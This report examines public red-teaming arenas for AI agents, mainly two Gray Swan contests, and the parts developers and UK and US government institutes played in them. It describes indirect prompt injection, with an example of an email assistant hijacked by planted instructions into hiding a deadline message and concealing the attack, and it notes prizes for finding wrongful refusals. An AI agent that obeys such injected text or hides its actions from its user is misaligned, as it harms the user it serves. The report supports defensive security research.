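# Developer, sponsor and government roles in public agent red-teaming arenas

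## What a public agent red-teaming arena is and who takes part

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. A public red-teaming arena is a website where anyone can sign up and try to make AI models misbehave under set rules, usually competing for prize money. In an agent red-teaming arena, the targets are agents, which are language models that act through tools such as an email account, a browser or a code shell. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent that misbehaves can send, delete or buy something.

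Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing and protection for AI systems, hosted the two contests used as the main cases here. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena came later and led to a paper in March 2026. AI companies whose models were under attack helped pay for both contests, as did the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, was also involved in both.

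### Prompt injection

Participants in these contests use prompt injection, text that makes a model act against its instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person chatting with the agent. The rules page for the 2025 contest, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, gives the example of a homework helper that ends up finishing a student's entire assignment. In an indirect injection, the attacker never talks to the agent but places the text in something it reads, such as an email or a web page, and the victim is the agent's own user. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also calls indirect injection "agent hijacking".

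*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the later arena, illustrates indirect prompt injection with an email assistant. A user asks the assistant to check for urgent messages, and the inbox contains a fake marketing email with instructions written by an attacker. The assistant follows them, marking an email about a critical deadline as read and leaving it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

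### Why fixed tests were not enough

The older way to measure a model's resistance to attack is a benchmark, a fixed list of scenarios and attacks that researchers run against each new model. Zou (2025), a co-author of the 2025 contest's paper, says in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that the scenarios are static and the attacks do not adapt to the model being tested. Real attackers who fail try something else, so a good score may mean only that a model resists attacks people have stopped using. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences with reported attack success rates of 0% that newer, adaptive attacks easily got past. CAISI makes the same case for competitions. Gray Swan (2024) gave another reason when it opened its platform in October 2024, saying that nobody can predict from professional red teaming what will happen once a model goes public.

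However, participants adapt their attacks only while the contest is running. Afterwards, Gray Swan selects some of the successful attacks (4,700 from the 2025 contest, 2,679 from the later one) and reruns them against other models. The collection then goes out of date like any other benchmark, so the company keeps holding contests and says it aims for quarterly updates.

The first contest, in September and October 2024, drew 631 people, who made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models. Gray Swan relaunched the arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. By that December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counted 19 challenges and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

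### How a round works

Each round begins with a scenario written by the organiser. In the later arena, each scenario specified an ordinary task for the agent, where the attacker's text would go, the forbidden action, and the criteria for success. Eighteen of the 41 scenarios gave the agent tools for work such as online shopping, finance or home automation. Another 15 placed it in a software project, and in the remaining eight it operated a graphical screen by mouse and keyboard. The forbidden action was always closely related to the agent's real task. For example, an assistant that sorts email has good reason to mark messages as read, so it is hard to spot when it does so wrongly.

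The organiser then connects the models, which participants see under false names. In 2025, some were models that their developers had not yet released.

Next the participant picks a scenario and a model and writes an attack by hand, since the platform's rules forbid scripts and bots. In the later arena, the participant could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to bring about. A real attacker would seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do. The participant typed the attack into its slot, read the agent's response, and either tried again or submitted the attack for judging. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them, of which the judges accepted 8,648 as breaks.

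In 2025 a panel of AI judges gave immediate verdicts, and participants who disagreed could appeal to human reviewers at UK AISI. The later arena used two automatic judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, and a language model graded the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, above all on whether the reply concealed the attack. A pass required more than 7 on every criterion. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. Gray Swan describes concealment as a condition of every success, but it seems that no judge graded the reply for concealment in the seven scenarios that used only the program.

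Prizes reward several kinds of effort. Half of the 2025 pool, $86,000, rewarded the most breaks, as ranked on leaderboards. The organiser divided another $45,000 among all the breaks, so each was worth a small sum, and set aside $25,800 for whoever first broke a given model on every scenario in a weekly wave. Another $10,000 went to people who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused, and $5,000 went to newcomers. In results published that May, Gray Swan (2025) reported that 161 people won prizes. Participants could score only once per model on each scenario. The top five each finished with 924 breaks and were ranked by speed.

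Last, the organiser distributes the data. After the later arena, participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models (which anyone can download), while UK AISI and CAISI received the full set.

### Attack success rate

The headline figure from an arena is the attack success rate: successful attacks divided by all attempts on a model. The same sum over all 13 models in the later arena gives

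8,648 ÷ 271,588 ≈ 0.032, or about 3.2%,

which is one break in every 31 attempts. Model by model, the rate ran from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% means one break in 200 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues found that breaks against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

The break rate depends heavily on the denominator. An attempt is any single try, whether or not the participant asked for a verdict. Dividing by submissions instead would give a rate of 12.8% for the same contest. The published figures for 2025 differ in a similar way. Gray Swan divides breaks by chats and gets 1.47% for the most robust model and 6.49% for the least. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the paper on that contest, gives an overall rate of 12.7%,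 which is too high to be an average of Gray Swan's figures. Its stated denominator is user sessions. At that rate, 62,000 breaks imply about 490,000 sessions, compared with 1.8 million attempts, so a session presumably includes several attempts.

The rate also depends on who took part and what the rules rewarded. A few skilled people account for a disproportionate share of the later arena's results, and where a second break on the same model and scenario earns nothing, a successful attacker has reason to move on. The rate works tolerably well for comparing models that faced the same crowd. It is a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed against a company's deployed agent, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

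### The two main cases in figures

The later arena most likely took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Its paper describes a three-week contest with a short opening wave and two main waves, but gives no calendar dates. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which joined for the final wave, both came out in November 2025, and the paper's analysis uses capability scores looked up on 28 January 2026. The contest could have started slightly earlier if the arena had either model before release.

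| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks, probably between November 2025 and January 2026 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 (final results omit 4) |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Breaks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Breaks per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
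| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Other counts of attempts in the later arena are lower, perhaps because some leave out the opening wave. The paper's introduction gives "240K+" and CAISI gives more than 250,000. The similarity between the two overall rates means little because the 2025 contest mixed direct and indirect attacks on an older set of models, while the later one accepted only indirect attacks and, in most scenarios, also required concealment.

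### Who does what

An arena involves six roles. The organiser runs the platform, builds the scenarios and holds the data. A developer is the company that made a model under attack, whether or not it takes part in the arena. Sponsors pay for prizes or running costs. A government institute is a state body that tests AI. Participants attack the models, and judges decide which attacks count as breaks.

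| Role | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Gray Swan | Gray Swan |
| Developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere, Mistral | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba |
| Sponsors | UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers | UK AISI and developers |
| Government institutes | UK AISI, US AI Safety Institute | UK AISI, CAISI |
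| Judges | AI judges, with appeals to UK AISI | A program and a language model |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 members of the public | 464 members of the public |

Participation is open, but Gray Swan requires entrants to be 18 or older, excludes people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, and bars its own staff from winning prizes. The company now says its pool has more than 23,000 red-teamers.

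Some organizations appear in several rows of the table. In 2025 UK AISI was the main sponsor, helped calibrate the automatic judges and ruled on every appeal. It also recruited through the contest, whose ten best participants won fast-tracked job interviews at UK AISI and Gray Swan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the contest, which ranked their own models.

Developers played a larger part in the later arena. Dziemian and colleagues state that Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions on its design. Three of its Claude models were among the targets, and one of them was the most robust. Meta helped develop the scenarios, which were then used to attack its own SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Employees of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and both government institutes are co-authors of the paper. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025),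 the page for another contest that autumn, lists Anthropic as a general sponsor of the arena alongside OpenAI, Amazon and UK AISI. These ties bear on whether such a contest is independent testing, though they don't show that anyone distorted a result.

Roles can overlap even more when a developer runs the contest itself. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a public contest, with $10,000 in prizes, in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. Microsoft ran the contest and had made one of the two target models, Phi-3-medium. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

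## How developers supply the models under attack

A developer can give the organiser of a red-teaming contest a model version that the public cannot use yet, help with a contest whose targets include a model it has already released, or take no part. Organisers can include released models without the developer's help by buying access to commercial models or downloading open-weight ones. A developer that takes part may influence which version people attack and with what settings, so its role matters when interpreting the results.

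*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* mentions "several pre-release models" among the 22 targets in the 2025 contest but doesn't name them. One was almost certainly OpenAI's o3, which launched ten days after the contest closed on 6 April 2025. Gray Swan's published results label it "o3-2024-04-03", where the year is presumably a slip for 2025. Most of the other labels, such as "anthropic/claude-3.7-sonnet:thinking", match the format used by OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. This suggests that Gray Swan reached those models the way any paying customer could, even when their developers were sponsoring the contest.

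Seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous afterwards at their developers' request. A pre-release model could still be named, as o3 was with OpenAI's permission, and an anonymous model could already have been released. The 15 named models come from six of the eight developers in the contest. None are from Google DeepMind or Amazon, so at least two of the seven anonymous models must belong to those companies.

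### The 13 models of the later arena

For the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the best evidence of who took part is the paper's author list and its statement of contributions.

| Developer | Models attacked | Documented part in the contest | Most likely relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Proposed it and commented on the design; co-authors | Cooperated; Opus 4.5 possibly pre-release |
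| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | Design partner; commented on the paper; co-authors | Cooperated on released models |
| Meta | SecAlign-70B | Helped build scenarios and advised on hosting its model; co-authors | Cooperated on a released open-weight model |
| Amazon | Nova 1 Premier, Nova 2 Lite | Design partner; no author | Probably cooperated |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Unclear |
| xAI | Grok 4 | None | Unclear, perhaps attacked through its public interface |
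| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | None | Probably took no part (open weights) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | None | Probably took no part (open weights) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 VL 235B | None | Probably took no part (open weights) |

Some of the table's entries are uncertain. Dziemian and colleagues name Amazon as a partner in designing the scenarios, but Amazon has no author on the paper, so a company can evidently be involved without one. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) gives a shorter list of design partners that omits Amazon. Google's role is the least clear. Google DeepMind co-sponsored the 2025 contest and, as Kahn reported, another in October 2026. Dziemian and colleagues credit unnamed "frontier labs" with sponsoring the contest they describe, and Google may have been among them.

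Participants may have attacked Claude Opus 4.5 before its launch, although Dziemian and colleagues don't describe any of the 13 models as pre-release. Opus 4.5 faced all 37 scenarios in the final results, so it was included from the first main wave. Gray Swan didn't add GPT-5.1 until the second wave, but OpenAI had launched that model on 12 November 2025, twelve days before Anthropic launched Opus 4.5. If Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 as soon as it came out, participants were already attacking Opus 4.5 before its launch. Gray Swan may instead have been slow to add GPT-5.1, in which case both models were already public.

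Who supplies a model can also affect how new it is. Anthropic's entries included its newest model. Google's only entry was Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that same November. Gray Swan tested Gemini 3 Pro only after the contest, by rerunning the saved attacks. Of these, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing the two companies by their arena results therefore means comparing Anthropic's latest model with one that Google had replaced or was about to replace.

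### Why participants see false names

In 2025 the false names came from stars and constellations. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Aldebaran and GPT-4o was Achernar. The published results list one such name per model, so participants apparently all saw the same names and could have shared findings about Aldebaran without knowing which model it was. Gray Swan's rules warned that trying to identify or name a model could lead to disqualification. Such a rule was probably necessary, because participants can recognize a model by its style, and many models will name their developer when asked.

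For the later arena, Gray Swan shuffled the models' false names separately for each participant and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The first model on the list was the default, so each participant started with a random model. Dziemian and colleagues say this was meant to reduce selection bias. With real names or a fixed order, participants might have favored a famous model or the one listed first.

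The false names spread attackers fairly evenly across models. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to how often a model broke. Attempts were spread less evenly, with about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5. The 2025 figures are uneven in the opposite direction. The five most robust models drew an average of about 104,000 attempts each, while the five least robust (excluding one that joined late) drew about 68,000. Participants couldn't score the same break twice, which is probably why they finished with weak models quickly and kept working on the strong ones. False names can't prevent this, because people learn which models are weak by attacking them.

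Anonymity also protects developers. Using a pre-release model's real name would reveal the product before its developer announced it. Participants could also post embarrassing replies from a named model while its developer was still working on it. In August 2025, Gray Swan ran a small contest for the hacker conference DEF CON with a single anonymised model and four prizes of $250. With only one target, there was no need to spread participants' effort evenly across models, so hiding the name must have served another purpose, most likely protecting the developer.

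Gray Swan hasn't always hidden the names of the models under attack. In October 2024 it announced that it was adding OpenAI's o1 models to its platform and offering $1,000 in bounties for revealing o1's hidden reasoning. OpenAI had already released o1 in preview, so naming it revealed nothing secret, and the bounty would have been hard to run without naming the model.

Anonymity mainly disadvantages participants and outside readers, who cannot check which models were attacked. When Gray Swan reports after a contest that Polaris was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, a participant who spent a month attacking Polaris cannot verify this, or that the version and settings stayed the same throughout. Giving each participant different names for the models makes checking harder still, because two people who want to compare transcripts don't know which of their models correspond. A developer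 can check more easily, at least if the organiser uses the developer's interface, because it can look at its own logs.

Keeping the models anonymous also makes the arena less realistic, and in this respect harder for attackers than real life. Someone who attacks a real product usually knows, or can find out, which company's model it uses, and can practise on that model beforehand. Participants who are not allowed to identify their target can't do this deliberately.

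### Filters, reasoning and the product people use

The Gemini 2.5 Pro in the arena differed slightly from what Google's customers use. A product built on a language model usually has other parts, including filters, which are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block suspected attacks. Dziemian and colleagues left filters out of their study. Some vendors turn them on by default for anyone who connects to their models, and Gray Swan asked for these to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues don't name the vendors or report whether all of them agreed. Some companies let any customer change such settings, so a missing filter doesn't prove that the developer took part.

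The advantage of removing filters is that the result then measures the model's own resistance. The drawback is that a ranking of bare models may not match a ranking of products. Suppose that attacks on one model succeed 2% of the time and attacks on another succeed 4% of the time. If only the second company uses a filter, and the filter stops three quarters of the attacks that would have worked, the success rate against its product is

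4% × (1 − 0.75) = 1%,

and the weaker model is now inside the safer product. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the arena's data rules out such a reversal.

Other tests, including Microsoft's contest, keep the defences on. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on that contest, cites as part of its motivation the lack of an established understanding of how different defences compare. The research organisation FAR.AI also tests safeguards and measures what it would cost an attacker to get past them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI tested whether models would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, not whether agents could be hijacked, so its results can't fill the gap in the arena's results.

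Gray Swan's practice may have changed since the later arena. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn in October 2026 that anything on the public Arena is a "guardrailed version" of a model. If guardrails include filters, Gray Swan asked for the opposite in the earlier contest. He may only have meant that the models have had their usual safety training, as the models in the earlier contest had.

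Reasoning is the other setting that varied. Many current models can work through a problem in a hidden draft before they answer, and developers often let users switch this on or off. Dziemian and colleagues disabled it for most models, to be fair to those that cannot reason this way, but left it on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The explanation is probably technical for the first two, since the Kimi K2 in the contest was the version that Moonshot built to reason, and Google offers no way to switch reasoning off entirely in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exception for Haiku 4.5 is harder to explain, because its users can turn reasoning off. It also complicates the paper's comparison of three Claude models, in which Opus 4.5 does better than Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 does better than Haiku 4.5, because only Haiku was reasoning.

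It isn't clear how much a model's reasoning setting matters. When Gray Swan reran the saved attacks on both versions of Kimi K2, 30% worked on the version that reasons and 35% on the one that doesn't. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 1.47% with reasoning and 1.61% without. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the rate rose from 4.23% at the ordinary setting to 4.75% with more reasoning. These differences are small next to the gaps between the best and worst models, but large enough to swap two adjacent models in a ranking. Dziemian and colleagues plan to test models with and without reasoning in their next contest.

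CAISI says that comparing models' arena results can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt. Dziemian and colleagues' warning about real deployments doesn't contradict this, because it concerns absolute rates rather than differences between models. The comparison is useful to a company that builds its own agent on a bare model and chooses its own filters and permissions. Someone who uses a developer's finished assistant learns much less from it, since the arena tested neither the assistant's filters nor the points at which it stops to ask the user for approval.

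### Models that join late

The 2025 rules provided for new models and scenarios each week. Participants made only 13,958 attack attempts on o3 and 35,350 on a model called Orion, which is still anonymous in the published results, compared with at least 57,000 on each of the other 20 models. According to the paper on the contest, o3's late arrival may have inflated its attack success rate of 2.50%.

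The inflation could come about in two ways. By the time o3 arrived, participants had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that worked on other models, so their first attempts on it were better than their first attempts on anything in early March. The scoring may also have mattered. If people collect the easy breaks first and can't score them twice, then later attempts go into the scenarios that are still unbroken, and the success rate falls over time. Imagine a model on which 5% of the first 14,000 attempts succeed, and 2% of the next 66,000. Its final rate would be

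(700 + 1,320) ÷ 80,000 ≈ 2.5%.

An equally robust model that joined in time for only the first 14,000 attempts would finish with 5% and look twice as weak.

Breaks in the later arena came at a steady pace, with no slow period at the end for a late model to miss, which gives some reason to doubt that the effect is this large. GPT-5.1 may look stronger than it is for a different reason. For several models, breaks began to come faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective attack and started reusing it. GPT-5.1 was the only model that did not receive that many attempts, so its attackers may have run out of time before they found what worked.

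GPT-5.1 also faced only the second-wave scenarios, while most other models' rates cover both waves. Comparing it with the other models' second-wave results alone would be fairer. Gray Swan later reran one fixed set of attacks on every model, which removes the timing problem, but those attacks came mostly from breaks of the weaker models.

Besides late entry, missing image support and an outage also made the tests unequal. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign-70B cannot read images, so they skipped the eight scenarios in which the agent operates a graphical screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate was 16.2% in those scenarios and 8.9% in the scenarios with ordinary tools. It would still have had the highest rate without the graphical scenarios, but by a much smaller margin. Access to SecAlign-70B also failed for a while in the middle of the contest, and the number of breaks against it levelled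 off until access was restored.

### When a developer changes the model before launch

If a developer puts a pre-release model in an arena, retrains it after participants break it many times, and then launches the new version under the name everyone expects, it is unclear which version the arena result applies to.

A red-teaming result applies to the version of the model that participants attacked, which may not be the version released. Critics will want to quote a bad result against the finished product, and developers will want to quote a good one in its favour. A developer with a bad result can say that it has since fixed the problem. But a change before launch that makes a bad result out of date would do the same to a good one, because retraining can also weaken a model's resistance.

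The distinction between pre-release and released models is easily lost, as happened with o3. The arena version seems to date from 3 April 2025, and the version OpenAI launched is dated 16 April. OpenAI may have changed a great deal in those thirteen days or nothing that matters here, but the paper on the contest refers to the model simply as o3. UK AISI was more careful in November 2025, when it described one of the models in its alignment evaluations as "a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5". From that label, readers can see that they shouldn't assume the result applies to the released model. Dates would be useful for released models too, since developers update them under the same name. Some labels in Gray Swan's 2025 results include a date, but "gpt-4o" doesn't, even though OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4o by then.

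A developer that says it fixed the problem could offer evidence by rerunning the successful attacks on the new version, but attacks don't work reliably even on an unchanged model. When Gray Swan reran attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. For the Claude and GPT families, 50% or somewhat more worked again. So if 100 attacks broke the pre-release version and only 50 of them break the launched one, the developer may have fixed half of the weaknesses or none. To find out, someone would have to run the attacks several times on both versions, and outsiders seldom have access to the old version after launch.

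Even a large drop in that comparison would show only that the new version resists the old attacks better. The developer may have trained it on those attacks or similar ones, and people who adapt to it might break it as often as before. Finding out would require a new round of attacks by people.

How well an arena result applies to a product also depends on what the developer changed after the test. If the developer only added a filter, the result still describes the model inside the product, but not how many of the attacks the filter stops. If the developer retrained the model, the old result doesn't measure the new version, though it is a reason to test that version and may help testers decide where to look.

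### Pre-release testing in 2026

The organiser now sells pre-release testing among its services. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* tells developers they can use the Arena to evaluate models before launch and cite the findings in their system cards, the documents that report a developer's tests of a model at release. Zou also mentions pre-release models when describing the company's competitions. Kahn says Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release.

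Much of this work may happen in private. Besides its public contests, Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI companies, with participants it has vetted and who have signed nondisclosure agreements. These arenas sometimes use models without guardrails. They suit developers with unreleased models, but a small group under contract lacks much of the number and variety of attackers that make a public arena useful.

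The public contests still test models anonymously. Gray Swan says it follows this practice and has tested 147 models since September 2024, but it does not say how many were unreleased at the time. Its November 2026 contest drew 4,508 people and tested 26 models, 24 of which appear in the published ranking.

A developer can also use the results of an arena without entering one. Gray Swan will run the saved attacks from the later arena against other models on request, and it has an automated attacker called Shade. Dziemian and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports an evaluation with Shade. Gray Swan's name in a system card may therefore refer to an arena, a test with saved attacks, or a test with Shade. Saved and automated attacks can be run privately on the final version just before launch, so the model doesn't change after the test, but neither method has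 thousands of people looking for new attacks on that version.

Some outside evaluators now get much closer to a developer's models than arena participants, who use a text box and a pseudonym. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. An evaluator inside the company could in principle find out which version of a model the public attacked and what the developer changed before launch.

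## What government institutes do in an arena

Gray Swan organised the 2025 contest that it named the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge. UK AISI, a British government institute, was the main sponsor and judge.

A government institute in an arena can write or review the scenarios, set the scoring rules, calibrate the automated judges, decide appeals, analyse the data afterwards, or only lend its name. Some of these jobs carry much more power than others. For example, an institute can overturn a verdict if it decides appeals, but the organiser can ignore its comments on a draft scenario.

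| Task | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Unclear; UK AISI staff are among the paper's authors | Feedback from both institutes |
| Scoring rules | Unclear | Feedback from both institutes |
| Calibrating automated judges | UK AISI helped | No documented role |
| Appeals | UK AISI; the US institute joined as co-judge on 2 April | No documented role |
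| Data analysis | UK AISI staff co-wrote the paper | CAISI contributed to the method; staff of both co-wrote the paper |
| Name | UK AISI in the title; both advertised as judges | Both named as partners |

### Judging the 2025 challenge

Calibrating the judges was probably UK AISI's most important job in 2025. Calibration usually means adjusting an automated judge until its verdicts mostly match those of human experts. The AI judges assessed every submission first, so an error in their standard would have affected the whole contest. Judges that are too strict reject real breaks and make every model look safer than it is. If they misclassify replies because of one model's style, that model ranks too high or too low.

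Gray Swan's published results don't include how many verdicts the experts checked or how often they agreed with the AI. The judges may have been fairly lenient. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the researchers later filtered the submissions with a stricter AI judge before choosing attacks for their benchmark. Presumably they thought some of the 62,000 breaks were doubtful.

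Participants used appeals to contest rejected breaks, so the appeals mostly corrected judges that were too strict. Participants had no reason to question breaks they had scored, and Gray Swan's rules don't mention a way for developers to do so. UK AISI's rulings could therefore add breaks to the total but probably removed few or none, and they didn't help developers when judges wrongly accepted a break.

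UK AISI's rulings on appeals could also change who received a $300 first-break bounty. A break accepted on appeal counted from the time of its original submission, so it could displace a later break that had appeared to win. Gray Swan's results don't give the number of appeals, so it is unclear whether UK AISI overturned a handful of verdicts or thousands.

The US institute had a much smaller part than UK AISI. Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April, four days before the contest closed, that the US AI Safety Institute had joined as co-judge. Three of the four waves were over by then. Gray Swan's rules page credits both institutes with calibrating the judges and hearing appeals, and the paper on the contest says both coordinated the evaluation. But in the results it published in May, Gray Swan credits UK AISI alone with helping to calibrate the judges and handling all the appeals, and calls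 the US institute a co-judge.

The May version is more plausible because the AI judges had been giving verdicts for more than three weeks before Gray Swan announced that the US institute had joined. The US institute may still have helped judge the last wave, including the harmless requests that agents had wrongly refused.

It isn't clear who wrote the 44 scenarios. According to the paper, its authors curated them all by hand, and their two main affiliations are Gray Swan and UK AISI. UK AISI's staff may have written some, reviewed them all, or left them to Gray Swan.

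### Feedback or co-design in the later arena

Both judges in the later arena were automatic, and neither institute had a documented part in individual verdicts. If the institutes influenced the results, they most likely did so earlier, through the design. In Gray Swan's announcement, Dziemian describes the competition as "designed in collaboration with UK AISI, US CAISI" and several developers. Readers could easily take this to mean that the institutes shared in the design decisions.

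In the paper's contribution statement, Dziemian and colleagues credit both institutes with feedback on the scoring structure, the scenarios and the writing of the paper. They credit Gray Swan with hosting the contest and building the benchmark.

The announcement is evidence that Gray Swan involved the institutes in the design, but it doesn't connect them to any particular decision. The contribution statement shows which parts of the design they commented on, but not whether Gray Swan changed anything as a result or whether an institute could have blocked a scenario it thought was unfair. The two accounts are compatible, since giving feedback is a form of collaboration, but together they support only the claim that Gray Swan consulted the institutes. If any outside organization co-designed the scenarios, the best candidate is Meta, which helped develop them.

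The evidence that CAISI helped design the contest is weaker than the evidence that UK AISI did. In the paper's section on design, Dziemian and colleagues name UK AISI and four developers as collaborators on the scenarios, but not CAISI. CAISI says it worked with the others to analyse the data and contributed to the analysis methodology. It describes the contest as hosted by Gray Swan and doesn't claim to have designed any of it. But it also says the data will let it give "further methodological feedback" on future contests, which implies that it had already given some. Most likely CAISI commented on the design and did most of its work on the analysis.

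Where the announcement and the paper's contribution statement differ, the contribution statement deserves more weight. Three CAISI employees and two UK AISI employees co-authored the paper, and co-authors can normally correct how a paper describes their work.

UK AISI's earlier work may also have influenced the scoring rules. Dziemian and colleagues say they based the threshold for agents' replies, more than 7 out of 10, on lessons from earlier contests, citing the 2025 challenge, and did not tune it on the new data. UK AISI had helped calibrate the judges in that challenge. The later arena added a test of whether the reply concealed the attack, so a threshold that suited the old criteria might not suit the new ones.

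### What the institutes gain

CAISI's own work shows why it wants fresh attack data. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes an experiment with AgentDojo, a public test suite by researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo places an agent in simulated settings for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of those attacks worked only 11% of the time.

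CAISI's staff and red-teamers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on held-out ones. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. The model had not changed, so a tester who stopped at 11% would have badly underestimated the risk. CAISI concludes that testers must adapt their attacks to each new system.

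A small team of experts can do this for one model but would struggle to match the variety that hundreds of competitors produce across 13 models. CAISI says it will use the competition data to improve its own security measurements and to advise on future contests. The two institutes already share some tests. The *AgentDojo* entry in Inspect Evals, UK AISI's public library of evaluations, describes how the US institute extended the suite during the joint exercise.

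CAISI had also published advice that the later arena did not follow. It recommends considering repeated attempts, because an attack that fails once can work the next time. When CAISI tried attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Gray Swan evaluated each attack only once per model. Dziemian and colleagues list this as a limitation and explain that the volume of attacks made repeats impractical. An institute with only an advisory role can't require repeated attempts. CAISI may not have raised the point, or Gray Swan may have been unable to act on it.

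UK AISI also gained a way to recruit red-teamers. The ten people who won fast-tracked interviews in 2025 had between 835 and 924 breaks each. The top score equals 21 models times 44 scenarios, so the leaders had probably broken nearly everything available. A month of such work may be better evidence of skill than a CV. UK AISI had a small conflict of interest, because it ruled on appeals that could move a candidate into the top ten.

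### Other contests with government backing

Governments supported public red teaming before either institute existed. In August 2023, visitors to the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas attacked language models in the Generative Red Team challenge. The event had 2,244 participants, who exchanged an average of about 74 messages each, according to the Business Wire press release *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and ran on a platform built by Scale AI.

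AI Village, one of the organisers, listed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Congressional AI Caucus and part of the National Science Foundation as supporters. Mislove (2023), then an official at the White House office, wrote in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office had given the organisers technical expertise to help design the challenge. The organisers used two government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework, to decide which risks to cover. The government therefore influenced what the challenge tested, but Mislove doesn't mention it having any role in judging the answers.

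*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes two American exercises in autumn 2024 in which government bodies were more directly involved. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence, which had also helped to organise the DEF CON event, ran both. The first was part of a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. NIST's programme defined the scenarios, in which participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers.

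In the second exercise, teams drawn from the first exercise's best performers attacked office software at a security conference. They also assessed whether NIST's own list of AI risks was useful for red teaming, so the government learned about its guidance as well as the models. Kennedy and colleagues describe Humane Intelligence's partner only as an undisclosed part of the US government. Because the partner is anonymous, it can't lend its reputation to the findings, and the public can't ask it to explain its role.

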